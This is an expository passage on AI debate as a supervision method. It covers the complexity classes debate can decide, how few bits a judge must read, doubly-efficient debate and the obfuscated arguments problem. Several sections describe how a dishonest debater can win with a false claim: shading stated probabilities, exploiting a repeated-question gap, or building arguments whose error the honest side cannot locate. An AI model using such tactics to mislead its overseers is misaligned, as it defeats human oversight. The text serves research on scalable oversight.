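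Every language in NEXP can be translated into a colouring problem of this kind, so debate with separate copies can decide all of NEXP. The game cannot decide any language outside NEXP, because a complete list of the copies' answers is a witness of exponential length, and a machine can check it against every pair that the challenger might name.

A winning strategy requires more of the challenger here than in an open game, because the challenger has to predict how the copies will answer in order to choose which pair to name. If each copy tosses its own coins, the judge can ask ten copies about each point and rule against the proponent whenever two of them disagree. The challenger then names two joined points whose most likely colours are the same, and the proponent wins less than 1% of the time. But if the copies shared secret coin tosses, they could choose together among many colourings with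 only a few flaws each, and the challenger would have to guess where the flaws were.

Earlier work had reached NEXP by related routes. Feigenbaum describes games in which a player cannot remember earlier questions and answers, and so acts much like a set of separate copies. These games decide exactly NEXP if only the proponent forgets, and exactly the complements of NEXP languages if only the challenger does. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed in *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols* that a judge who tosses coins can decide exactly NEXP without a challenger, by questioning two provers who cannot communicate.

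The challenger is still useful when part of the computation is a human judgement. Babai and colleagues mention an earlier proof that two-prover systems can fail in the presence of an oracle, even for languages whose no-instances have short witnesses. The colouring game avoids this problem because the challenger names a single pair of points. If it takes a human judgement to tell whether two points are joined, the judge can ask for that judgement about this pair alone.

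### Judges with almost no memory

Open debate adds nothing to the languages a judge can decide if the judge tosses no coins and its memory has a fixed size, however long the input. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with no memory beyond their state decide only the regular languages, such as the strings with an even number of 1s, and an ordinary machine of that kind can decide those alone. However, replacing an alternating machine with five states can take an ordinary one with 2<sup>32</sup> states, over four billion.

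A few coin tosses let a weak judge decide many more languages. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz studied judges who have a fixed amount of memory, toss a fixed number of coins and read the debate once from beginning to end. In open debates, these judges can decide exactly the languages in P. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) also characterizes what they can decide when the proponent sees only some of the challenger's messages, or none.

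The method works because several heads on the input can replace a logarithmic amount of memory. The proponent reports what every head reads at each step, and the judge secretly picks one head and follows only that one. With four heads, a false report has at least a one in four chance of being about the head the judge follows, and a fixed number of repetitions makes the chance of missing a lie as small as desired. The judge cannot decide any language outside P, because an alternating machine with logarithmic memory can track what the judge would do under every outcome of the coin tosses.

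In this construction the judge rarely accepts a false claim, but may never reach a verdict on it. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (2026) meets the stricter standard, under which the judge must also reject false claims with high probability.

| Rules | Languages the judge can decide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open debate, k messages | ΣₖP | Irving and colleagues; Chandra and colleagues |
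| Open debate, polynomially many messages | PSPACE | Chandra and colleagues; Feigenbaum |
| Private messages, one round | PSPACE | Kol and Raz; Feigenbaum |
| Private messages, polynomially many rounds | EXP | Kol and Raz; Feigenbaum |
| Proponent cannot remember earlier answers | NEXP | Feigenbaum |
| Open debate, judge with fixed memory and no coins | Regular languages | Chandra and colleagues |
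| Open debate, judge with fixed memory and a fixed number of coins | P | *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* |

Except in the last two rows, the judge has polynomial time.

### What this suggests for supervising AI systems

Irving and colleagues compare tasks that people can demonstrate to P, tasks that people can assess to NP, and debate to PSPACE. In principle, debate could therefore let people reward correct answers to questions far harder than any they could answer or check alone. The reason an answer is correct may be an exponentially large tree of arguments and replies. People see only one path through that tree, but the path is informative because each debater has a strong incentive to choose the best moves. With human judges, this depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

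The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger extended the comparison to other proposals in 2020. Hubinger says a proposal reaches a class if a person limited to polynomial time can set up the training so that any model that performs perfectly at it solves every problem in the class. The list below is Hubinger's corrected version, from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

- P: imitation learning, in which a model copies what a person would do.
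- PSPACE: debate.
- EXP: three proposals in which people answer questions or assess answers with the help of the model in training, namely imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling. Market making is also here. It trains one model to predict what a person will conclude and another to find arguments that would change the prediction.
- NEXP: debate with cross-examination of separate copies.
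- R, the languages that some machine can decide with no limit on time: versions of imitative amplification and market making in which messages may contain pointers to texts of any length.

Each class in the list is a lower bound on what the proposal can achieve, and a higher class does not make a proposal safer. The EXP proofs use the same idea as the game about single cells. To say what a cell holds after step i, the person asks the model about a few cells at step i − 1. A debate like this would need exponentially many rounds. Amplification avoids those rounds, and so gets from PSPACE to EXP, by assuming more about training, namely that it has already made the model's answers right at every earlier step. One wrong answer near the start could make all the later ones wrong.

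One objection is that nobody can build all-powerful debaters. If P ≠ PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, then no algorithm solves the hardest PSPACE problems in polynomial time, and real AI systems will not play these games perfectly in general. A theorem about perfect play therefore gives no direct guarantee about trained systems.

Irving and colleagues agree that feasible learning algorithms will not reach all of PSPACE, and they call their complexity arguments "analogies only". The analogy is meant to show that the limit lies in the models and our ability to train them, "not the supervisory signal". Other defenders compare the theorem to a proof that a learning algorithm would find the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. No real training run meets those conditions, but an algorithm that failed even under them would be a poor place to start. Complexity classes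 also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, and a problem in a hard class can have many instances that a good program handles well. For example, Go programs play far better than any human without searching the whole game tree.

These are good reasons to prefer one protocol to another, but they do not justify trusting a verdict on a question that is too hard for the debaters. In a debate about the number of primes of up to 200 bits, a proponent might announce the true total by luck and still lose, because it could not divide the total correctly among smaller ranges and would end up defending a false number for a range short enough for the challenger to count. In the colouring game, a proponent whose claim is false can win if only one joined pair out of an astronomical number has matching colours and the challenger cannot find it.

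## How little of the debate the judge has to read

An open debate can settle any question in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge, but that judge may have to read the whole transcript. When the judge is a person, reading is the expensive part. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count only the bits that the judge reads. For an input of n bits, they find that a fixed multiple of log n is enough for any question that such a debate can settle. (All logarithms here are to base 2.)

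Let f be a function that maps each n-bit input x to 0 or 1. Both debaters know x. They take turns writing single bits for a number of rounds fixed in advance, and then the judge starts to read. The judge may read any bit of x or of the transcript, and may choose each bit based on the ones it has already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which some debate gives the side arguing for the correct value of f(x) a winning strategy and the judge never reads more than ℓ bits. DQC(f) does not count the length of the transcript or the debaters' work.

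### Walking down a circuit

A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each turn two bits into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose the proponent claims that the strings a = 1011 and b = 1001 are equal. A circuit can test this by comparing the strings bit by bit and combining the four results with three AND gates.

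To test the claim that the circuit outputs 1, the debaters trace a path from the output back to a single input bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so at each AND gate the challenger picks an input it claims is 0. At each OR gate, the proponent picks an input it claims is 1. Here the challenger picks the half that covers places 3 and 4, and then place 3. The comparison at place 3 is an OR, "both bits are 1, or both are 0". The proponent picks "both are 1", and the challenger picks b₃. The judge reads these four choices to learn where the path ended, then reads b₃, finds a 0 and rules for the challenger.

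The judge has read five bits, one for each of the circuit's four levels and one of the input. In general, DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1. The side defending the true value can always win, because an AND gate with value 0 has an input with value 0, and an OR gate with value 1 has an input with value 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted the walk from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson, in which one player holds an input where f is 0, the other holds an input where f is 1, and they exchange messages until they find a position where the two inputs differ. They state the theorem for circuits with any kind of gate, but prove it only for circuits of AND and OR gates with negation at the inputs. At an exclusive-or gate, one debater would have to state the values of both the gate's inputs and the other choose which value to dispute, so this step would take two bits instead of one.

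The walk does not help with deep circuits. If the depth is n, the judge reads n + 1 bits, when it could instead have read the whole input and worked out the answer alone.

### Pointing to one wrong gate

For deep circuits, the proponent writes down the value of every gate and the challenger names one gate. The judge reads the gate's number, its written value and its two inputs. The challenger wins if the value does not follow from the inputs, or if the gate is the output gate and its written value is 0. (In the paper the side arguing for 0 does the writing, which makes no difference.)

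With the same two strings, the proponent might write this:

| Gate | It should be 1 exactly when | True value | Written value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ = b₁ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a₂ = b₂ | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | a₃ = b₃ | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | a₄ = b₄ | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | gates 1 and 2 are both 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | gates 3 and 4 are both 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | gates 5 and 6 are both 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values written for gates 3, 6 and 7 are false, but those for gates 6 and 7 follow correctly from the values written for their inputs. A challenger who named gate 6 would lose, so the challenger has to name gate 3, where the error enters. The judge then reads six bits (the three bits of the number 3, the written value 1, a₃ = 1 and b₃ = 0) and rules for the challenger. The proponent could have put the error at another gate but could not have avoided one, because if every value followed from its inputs, every value would be true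 and gate 7 would be 0.

So DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3, however deep the circuit is. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads at most 43 bits. The transcript is much longer than in the walk, though, because it contains a bit for every gate instead of one for every level.

### Why O(log n) bits decide exactly PSPACE/poly

A circuit handles inputs of only one length. The definition of DQC likewise allows a different judge for each length, and it does not require a program that can produce them all. To describe what these judges can decide, we need a class with the same freedom.

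A machine with advice receives an extra string along with its input. The string depends only on the input's length and is guaranteed to be correct. PSPACE/poly is the class of languages that a machine can decide in polynomial space with advice of polynomial length. It includes languages that no program can decide without advice. For example, if all programs are numbered, one such language is the set of strings of n 1s for which the n-th program halts. A machine can decide this language with one bit of advice for each length.

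Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that DQC(f) is O(log n) exactly when f is in PSPACE/poly.

Suppose first that f is in PSPACE/poly. Then it has an open debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge, and a circuit of polynomial size m can apply that judge's rule, with the advice built in. The debaters hold this debate, then dispute what the circuit would output on their transcript. One writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to one of them. The actual judge checks only that gate, so it reads log m + 3 bits, or 3 log n + 3 if m is n³. Applying the trick again gains nothing, because a judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2<sup>ℓ</sup> gates, so the new judge would read about ℓ + 3 bits.

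Now suppose the judge reads at most a · log n bits, for some constant a. Each position it reads depends only on the bits it has already read, so all its possible behaviour fits into a branching table with fewer than n<sup>a</sup> entries. A polynomial-time judge can take this table as the advice and follow it.

The transcript may still be too long, but the table lists fewer than n<sup>a</sup> places, so the debaters can skip every round that the judge never reads. If an honest debater's later moves depend on what the opponent would have written in a skipped round, the honest debater can assume it was a 0, because the honest strategy wins against every opponent, including one who writes 0 there. The result is an open debate of polynomial length, which a machine with polynomial space can decide.

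### At least log n bits, even with coin tosses

The branching table also gives a lower bound. Suppose f depends on every input bit, meaning that for each bit there is some input where flipping that bit changes the answer. If the judge's table did not include bit i, flipping it on such an input would leave the game and its winner unchanged, so the judge would be wrong about one of the two inputs. The table must therefore include all n bits. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits has at most 2<sup>ℓ</sup> − 1 entries in its table, so ℓ is greater than log n. The two four-bit strings have eight input bits in total, and their DQC is either 4 or 5.

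Some functions meet this bound exactly. A multiplexer takes N data bits and an address of log N bits, and outputs the data bit at that address. Without any debaters, the judge can compute the output by reading the address and that data bit, which is log N + 1 bits. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) proves that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for this function needs at least 2N + log N − 2 gates, so the upper bound from circuit size is at least three bits too high for this function.

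Choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps the judge, even if it may be wrong with probability up to 1/3. For each i, take two inputs that differ only in bit i and have different answers. Suppose the debater who is right on the first input plays the honest strategy for that input, and the other debater plays the honest strategy for the second. The same transcript can then arise on both inputs, so the judge can tell them apart only by reading bit i.

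Whatever the coins show, a judge who reads fewer than log n − 3 bits has fewer than n/8 entries in its table. For at least seven in eight pairs of inputs, it never reads the bit that distinguishes the two, so it gives both the same answer and is wrong on one of them. Its error rate over all inputs is therefore at least 7/16, which is more than 1/3. So a judge with coins has to read at least log n − 3 bits. For a million-bit input, that is 17 bits, compared with 20 for a judge without coins.

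This bound comes entirely from counting the bits of the input that the judge reads. Complexity theorists have known since the 1990s that every language in PSPACE has a debate in which a coin-tossing judge reads only a constant number of bits of the transcript, but that count excludes the input.

### Are twenty bits enough for a million?

If every input bit matters, a judge needs at least log₂(1,000,000) queries for a million-bit input, which is just under 20. The upper bounds are higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs about 20 queries for an input of this size, however hard the problem is, but that figure reflects only the lower bound.

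To compare two strings of half a million bits each, the circuit needs 999,999 gates, and the judge reads 23 bits. At the same input length n, the judge reads 43 bits for a problem that takes n² gates and 63 bits for one that takes n³. For a bisection debate about a machine with a million cells of memory, a rough count of the gates in the judge's rule gives about 50 bits. The number of bits the judge reads therefore grows with the complexity of the problem, but only logarithmically.

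The figure of a few dozen bits does not hold outside PSPACE/poly. There are far more functions of a million bits than possible tables for a judge who reads few bits, so for nearly all of these functions the judge would have to read nearly the whole input. No feasible debate could settle those that require this anyway, so a few dozen bits is a fair summary for practical purposes.

### What a higher lower bound would show about circuits

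Since DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3, proving that the judge must read many bits also proves that every circuit for f is large. For example, if DQC(f) ≥ log n + 6, then log(size) ≥ log n + 3, so every circuit for f has at least 8n gates.

When Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed this out in February 2026, a lower bound of 8n gates would have been a record for a problem in P, or even in NP. Most functions need exponentially many gates, but proving that a particular function needs many is very hard. The usual method is to fix input bits and count the gates this eliminates. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) puts the best lower bounds at about 5n for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and 3.1n for circuits that may use any two-input gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their 8n with the 5n. But pointing to a wrong gate works for any two-input gates,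 so a bound of log n + 5, which gives 4n, would already have beaten the 3.1n.

These records were beaten in the autumn. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that Mishra and Santhanam had raised 3.1n to 3.5n, and a revision in November raised it to about 4n. Later that month OpenAI proved a lower bound, in a model called tensor networks, for element distinctness, the question whether all the numbers in a list are different. Daniel Weis used it to show that a language in P needs more than any fixed multiple of N gates for long enough inputs of N bits. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) gives the bound as a constant times N(log N)<sup>η</sup>, for some η greater than 0. The checking project Go Check Yourself rebuilt OpenAI's proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and also used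 Lean to prove the translation from circuits to networks that extends the bound to circuits. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes this work and lists an explicit value for η as still open. A bound of log n + 6 on DQC would therefore no longer give a record for large n.

The new circuit bound does not mean that the judge must read more. In a debate on element distinctness, the judge needs only to fetch and compare the two entries that the challenger names. A circuit can do that with fewer than 8N gates, so the debaters can reduce the judge's reading to about log N + 6 bits by pointing to a wrong gate in that circuit. Deciding distinctness without the debaters' help takes a larger circuit because the circuit has to find the repeated number itself. To give a new circuit record now, a DQC bound would have to exceed log n by an amount that grows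 with n.

### Work, records and judgements outside the count

DQC requires only that winning strategies exist. If the debate is about a circuit of feasible size, the honest debaters only have to evaluate the circuit. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, they must first play the original debate perfectly, and no known algorithm can do that in feasible time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge would need to read if the debaters had limited computing power.

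The record can also be very long. For a million-bit input and a circuit of n² gates, the proponent writes a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, and the challenger has to check them. The record must be complete and unchangeable before the challenger points to a gate. Otherwise the proponent in the table above could wait for the challenger to name gate 3, change it to 0, and leave the false 1 at gate 6, which the judge will not look at.

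A machine can check a single AND gate, but people are needed for steps such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* counts queries to the human-judgement oracle instead of bits, and each query is a whole question. If the question is about a thirty-page study, the person may have to read all thirty pages to answer it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how such queries would change the total.

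*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some computations may not break down into steps a person can judge. It replies with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. A person can check one step of a Turing machine, but the parties must first agree on a machine that computes the answer they care about, and nobody can write one that identifies a "clear methodological flaw".

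Early evidence from language models fits the idea that a judge can rule well after reading little of the debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for some pairings of models, the judge got almost all its useful information from the critic's opening speech and little from the later rebuttals. The judge's limited ability to verify what it read held the results back.

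## Debaters with limited computing time: writing out the whole computation

The theorems about PSPACE guarantee that the honest side can win, but they don't limit the computing time it needs. A protocol could satisfy them even if the honest side could win only by searching through every possible answer, which no trained model can do. Rewarding a model for winning could then teach it a less honest strategy that takes less computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore look for protocols in which the honest side can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time. They call this doubly-efficient debate.

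### What the honest side may spend

A debate protocol is doubly-efficient if the honest debaters run in time polynomial in the input length n, the judge runs in time at most linear in n and in the length l of a query, and the number of queries the judge makes to the oracle O grows more slowly than n, or ideally stays constant. "Doubly" means that both the honest debaters and the judge must be efficient.

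The limit on computing time applies only to honest play. A protocol's designers can prescribe how the honest side plays, but they cannot know what strategy a dishonest model will use, so they assume the worst. In their talk slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as making it harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Limiting the honest side's computing time also limits what debate can decide. Anyone who can run both honest strategies against each other and apply the judge's rule can learn the answer without holding a debate. So a doubly-efficient debate can decide only problems that a polynomial-time machine could decide alone, given random coins and unlimited access to human answers, though the debate uses fewer of those answers.

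### Naming one wrong step in a complete record

When human answers are not random, the protocol takes two messages. The proponent writes out the whole run of M on x, with one entry for each step and the output as the last entry. The challenger names one step and the earlier entries that M reads to compute it. The judge reads those entries, computes the step, and rules for the proponent if the result matches the proponent's entry for that step.

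In the eight-step example used for bisection, a proponent who falsely claims that 3 leads to 5 might write 3, 7, 15, 14, 10, 4, 9, 2, 5. The challenger names the 10, the first entry that differs from the true run, and the judge finds that 14 leads to 12 instead. As with the gates of a circuit, a record that ends in a false result must contain a wrong step.

The rules published by Brown-Cohen and colleagues need two repairs. First, the judge never checks that the last entry is "accept", so a proponent with a false claim could copy out the true run, which ends in "reject", and win because it contains no wrong step. Second, the judge relies on the challenger to say which earlier entries matter, so a dishonest challenger could make a correct step look wrong by pointing to a value that the machine has since overwritten. One remedy for the second problem is to use a machine whose head follows the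 same route on every input of a given length, so that the judge can work out where to look. In a circuit, the wiring shows the judge where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later applied the same two-message idea to circuits to show how few bits a judge has to read.

Here is how the costs compare with those of bisection, for a machine that takes T steps, uses S cells and makes queries of length l:

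| | Bisection | Writing out every step |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debaters' time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(l log T) |
| Judge's oracle queries | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Challenger's messages | about log T | 1 |
| Length of what the proponent writes | about S log T | about T |

The judge's time no longer depends on the machine's memory. Suppose a program fills a trillion cells in a trillion steps and its queries are 10,000 bits long. A bisection judge would read about 40 configurations of a trillion cells each. With a written record, the judge reads about 10,000 entries and their addresses, or about 400,000 bits in total. But the record for the fifty-cell binary counter would have more than 10<sup>15</sup> entries, while bisection needs only about three thousand symbols.

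Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify this as debate with cross-examination. They use the term for both reading selected places in a transcript and questioning separate copies of a debater, but only the selective reading is relevant so far.

### When people disagree about the answer

A written record works less well if the answers are random. Suppose one rater in four would say that a study has a clear flaw. A proponent who wants to exclude the study can write "flaw", and the challenger cannot call this wrong, since some raters would say it. Over a hundred such studies, the proponent could choose whichever answers suited its conclusion. It therefore has to state the probability of each answer and let the answer be drawn at random.

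In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for this case, the debate builds the record one entry at a time.

1. The proponent states a probability p that the next entry is 1, given the entries so far. For an ordinary step of the machine, p is 0 or 1. For a query, it is the share of people who would answer yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, which gives a number z.
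3. The next entry is 1 if z is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. The challenger may now stop the debate and dispute p.
5. If the challenger does so, the judge puts that one question to r people. The challenger wins if the share who say yes differs from p by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise the proponent wins. The number d sets how precise the proponent has to be.
6. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict.

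Suppose p is 0.75 and the debaters supply 0.70 and 0.55. The sum is 1.25, so z is 0.25 and the entry is 1. If one debater chooses uniformly at random and the other cannot see that choice, z is uniform whatever the other debater does. But a proponent who saw the 0.55 could make the entry 0 by answering with 0.35, since z would then be 0.90. To prevent this, the protocol asks separate copies of the debaters for the numbers. With language models, this can just mean querying the same model with the earlier messages removed.

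In the caffeine example, the proponent carries out the researcher's plan and lists the evidence for each decision, such as the passage that explains why a study is included or excluded. Suppose it excludes one study and claims that three people in four would find a clear flaw in that study. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks human raters about that study alone, and the proponent wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

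### How small errors add up

Both debaters estimate the probabilities from samples, so neither can know them exactly. The honest challenger therefore disputes p only if p differs from its own estimate by at least 1/(2d). A dishonest proponent can then bias every probability slightly in its own favour.

The effect of a small error in the stated probabilities depends on the plan. Suppose a plan has 1,000 questions and accepts only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 99.87%, the plan accepts 27% of the time, so the right verdict is no. If the proponent overstates each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, to 99.97%, the plan accepts 74% of the time and the verdict changes to yes.

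Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such plans with a condition on the machine. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

|P[M<sup>O</sup>(x) = 1] − P[M<sup>O′</sup>(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max<sub>z</sub> |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|.

So if each answer's probability changes by at most some small amount, the chance that M accepts changes by at most K times that amount. A machine that runs for T steps always satisfies this with K around T, but the protocol is useful only when K is much smaller. For the plan that needs a thousand yeses, K is at least 468. A plan that picks one of its questions at random and returns the answer has K = 1, however many questions it has.

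The authors contrast the mean of n yes-or-no answers, which small errors barely affect, with their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the number of yeses is odd and 0 otherwise. If a thousand people are all certain to say no, the exclusive-or is always 0. If each of them says yes one time in a thousand, it is 1 in 43% of polls. The authors consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic, since one person could flip the result even if the polling were perfect.

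Many real plans are more like a majority vote, where K depends on how close the vote is. If two thirds of people would say yes to each question, K is about 6, regardless of the number of questions. If people are almost evenly split, K is about 0.8 times the square root of the number of questions. The judge's queries grow with K², so with an almost even split they grow in proportion to the number of questions, and the debate doesn't save the judge any queries.

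The definition also has a gap when a plan repeats a question. Suppose a plan repeats one question ten million times and accepts if the first half of the answers contains at least 10,000 more yeses than the second half. Under any single oracle, yes is equally likely in both halves, so the plan almost never accepts, and K is small. Now suppose the true probability is 50%, but the proponent states 50.2% throughout the first half and 49.8% throughout the second. With d = 150, the honest challenger tolerates errors of this size. The first half will then have about 20,000 more yeses than the second, and the proponent wins with a false claim. The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the stated probabilities fit a single altered oracle. Numbering the questions, so that each repetition counts as a new one, closes the gap, because K is then large for this plan and the theorem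 no longer applies to it.

### Where three fifths and twenty million come from

By the theorem, any language decided by a K-Lipschitz machine in time T has a debate protocol with completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The judge makes O(K²) queries and runs in time O(K² + l log T), and the honest debaters run in time O(K²T log T).

If the challenger never stops the debate, the debaters have in effect run M with a slightly different crowd of people, whose probabilities differ from the original crowd's by less than 1/d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d to 150K, rounded up, so this changes the chance of acceptance by less than 1/150. When the claim is true, M accepts with probability above 2/3, so the altered run accepts with probability above 0.66. The proponent may misestimate a probability at some step, and the judge's poll may give a misleading result. These two kinds of sampling error each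 reduce this probability by about 2%, leaving 0.634, which is more than 3/5.

A dishonest challenger can also watch the entries appear and stop the debate when they favor the proponent. But stopping leads to a poll that an honest proponent wins at least 49 times in 50, so it helps only a challenger who was otherwise almost certain to lose.

When the claim is false, M accepts with probability below 1/3. Shading the probabilities adds at most 1/150, and sampling errors add at most 1/25 and 1/50. These bounds sum to exactly 2/5.

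The judge's poll has r = 192 · d² · ln 100 people, where ln is the natural logarithm. For K = 1 this gives 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million human judgements. This number does not depend on T, so it is the same for a plan with a thousand questions as for one with a trillion. Anyone whose plan needs far fewer than twenty million judgements would do better to ask all the questions in the plan. For the majority vote with K = 6, the poll grows to 716 million.

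It is so large because the judge must measure opinion very precisely. With d = 150, the statement that three in four people see a flaw passes only if the poll finds a share between 74.83% and 75.17%. An opinion poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Much of the twenty million comes from loose bounds in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound on sampling error, cuts the poll to a sixth of its size. Adding the terms above carefully also shows that d = 48K is enough for 3/5 and 2/5. Together these changes reduce the poll for K = 1 to about 340,000 people. That is still far too many for a single training example, although the judge needs the poll only if the challenger stops the debate. The proposal is to keep running the debate after training but poll nobody. Users would trust the proponent's output as long as the challenger did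 not object.

The honest debaters sample even more. They draw 192 · d² · ln(100T) answers at each step. For K = 1 and a thousand steps, that is about 50 million answers per step and 50 billion in all. These are predicted answers, so they take no human time, and the sampling would be unnecessary if a model could output a good probability directly.

The need for accuracy is harder to avoid. The proponent's predictions must be accurate to within a fraction of a percentage point on every question in the plan, because a dishonest challenger will dispute the least accurate one. If the model overestimates by one percentage point how many people would see a flaw in a single study, an honest proponent can lose the whole debate over that study, even if including it would not have changed the conclusion about caffeine.

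### What the computer-checked proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to "trust the formalized constants". The figure of twenty million therefore comes from the proof in the paper, and it also appears in the published ICML version.

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced the Lean proof to other Lean users, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean version gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether these were marks out of five, and Irving explained that they are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. A false claim that loses with probability 3/5 wins with probability 2/5, so the Lean version agrees with the paper.

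The Lean protocol uses a built-in coin instead of the two random numbers, so its proof does not cover the joint coin toss. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, adds that the proof measures time only in oracle queries and does not deal with memory. The proof also assumes a slightly weaker Lipschitz condition, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. The code passes the whole record so far to the debaters and the judge at every step. The record grows at each step, so no question is ever repeated and the trick with the repeated question does not arise.

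### Debating a plan along with its result

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a researcher who supplies no plan and only asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The AI system must produce a plan, justify each step and carry it out. The plan and its justification serve as the witness w. The machine M checks that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then executes the plan. The parties debate M's run on x and w, with the same limits on resources as before.

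When people's answers are random, the languages that fit this pattern form the class MA<sup>O</sup>, where MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. If x is in the language, M accepts with probability above 2/3 for some witness; otherwise, it accepts with probability below 1/3 for every witness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard these problems as arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired effect.

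The condition on false claims is hard to meet. If the right answer about caffeine is no, then no plan can both satisfy the raters and come out as yes. But there are many defensible ways to select and analyse studies, and someone who tries enough of them can often find one that gives the answer they want. If such a plan exists, the definition counts x as a yes-instance, and the honest challenger loses because no step is wrong. The instructions in M would have to guard against this, for example by making the proponent justify its plan against the alternatives.

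### The argument has to exist in full

All these protocols spare people from reading a long argument, but the proponent still has to write it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name this as a key limitation. The debaters must be able to produce a complete chain of reasoning in natural language that people could judge correct by reading all of it carefully. They would have to justify every clause of a contract, for example, or explain every piece of code in a large program in a way that a person could check.

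Some correct answers may have no such argument of reasonable length. For example, a model trained on billions of sentences may translate a word correctly because of patterns spread across all of them, and an argument a person could check might have to cite much of that text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that very capable systems may carry out polynomial-time computations with no human-checkable transcript of polynomial length.

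Even a polynomial bound may be too loose in practice. If a system solves a problem in a million steps, and the version that people can check takes the square of that number, the proponent has to write out a trillion steps. The honest debaters' time is still O(T log T), but T is the length of the human-checkable version, so the honest side may lack the computing time to debate a question that it can answer easily.

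Debates with all-powerful debaters avoid writing out the whole computation, because the proponent expands only the part of the argument that the challenger disputes. The proponent states a few large claims, the challenger picks one, and the proponent breaks that one into smaller claims. Debaters with limited time could try the same approach, but the challenger may know that one of the claims is false and still be unable to tell which.

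## When the challenger knows an argument is false but cannot find the error

Theorists expected that debaters would sometimes be unable to play perfectly, and debates between people showed how easily a dishonest debater can cause this. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. A year later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a difficulty they could not fix, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often make an argument that both debaters know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error.

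### Debates between people about physics

In each debate, an honest debater defended the correct answer to a physics question from the book *Thinking Physics*, and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The judge knew less physics than either debater. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts; the level stays the same. Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted them to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, because a small statistical improvement would not have shown that honesty had a clear, systematic advantage. Applicants for judge had to get five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

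The first debates were free-form and did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject. Barnes and colleagues then introduced stricter rules. Each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and the other raised objections. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round won the debate. The rules also simulated letting each debater question separate copies of the other. Because people cannot be copied, a debater who got an unexpected answer could instead return to the earlier round and continue from there.

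These rules helped with evasion and ambiguity, but the honest debater could still fail to find a flaw. This happened to Barnes while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Without friction they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where water flows faster, and argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt further. The honest side was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistaken step.

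As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Their conclusion rests on the judgement of experienced debaters, because they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. They also give no success rates, so we can't tell from these debates how often the tactic would succeed.

### How to build an argument with a hidden error

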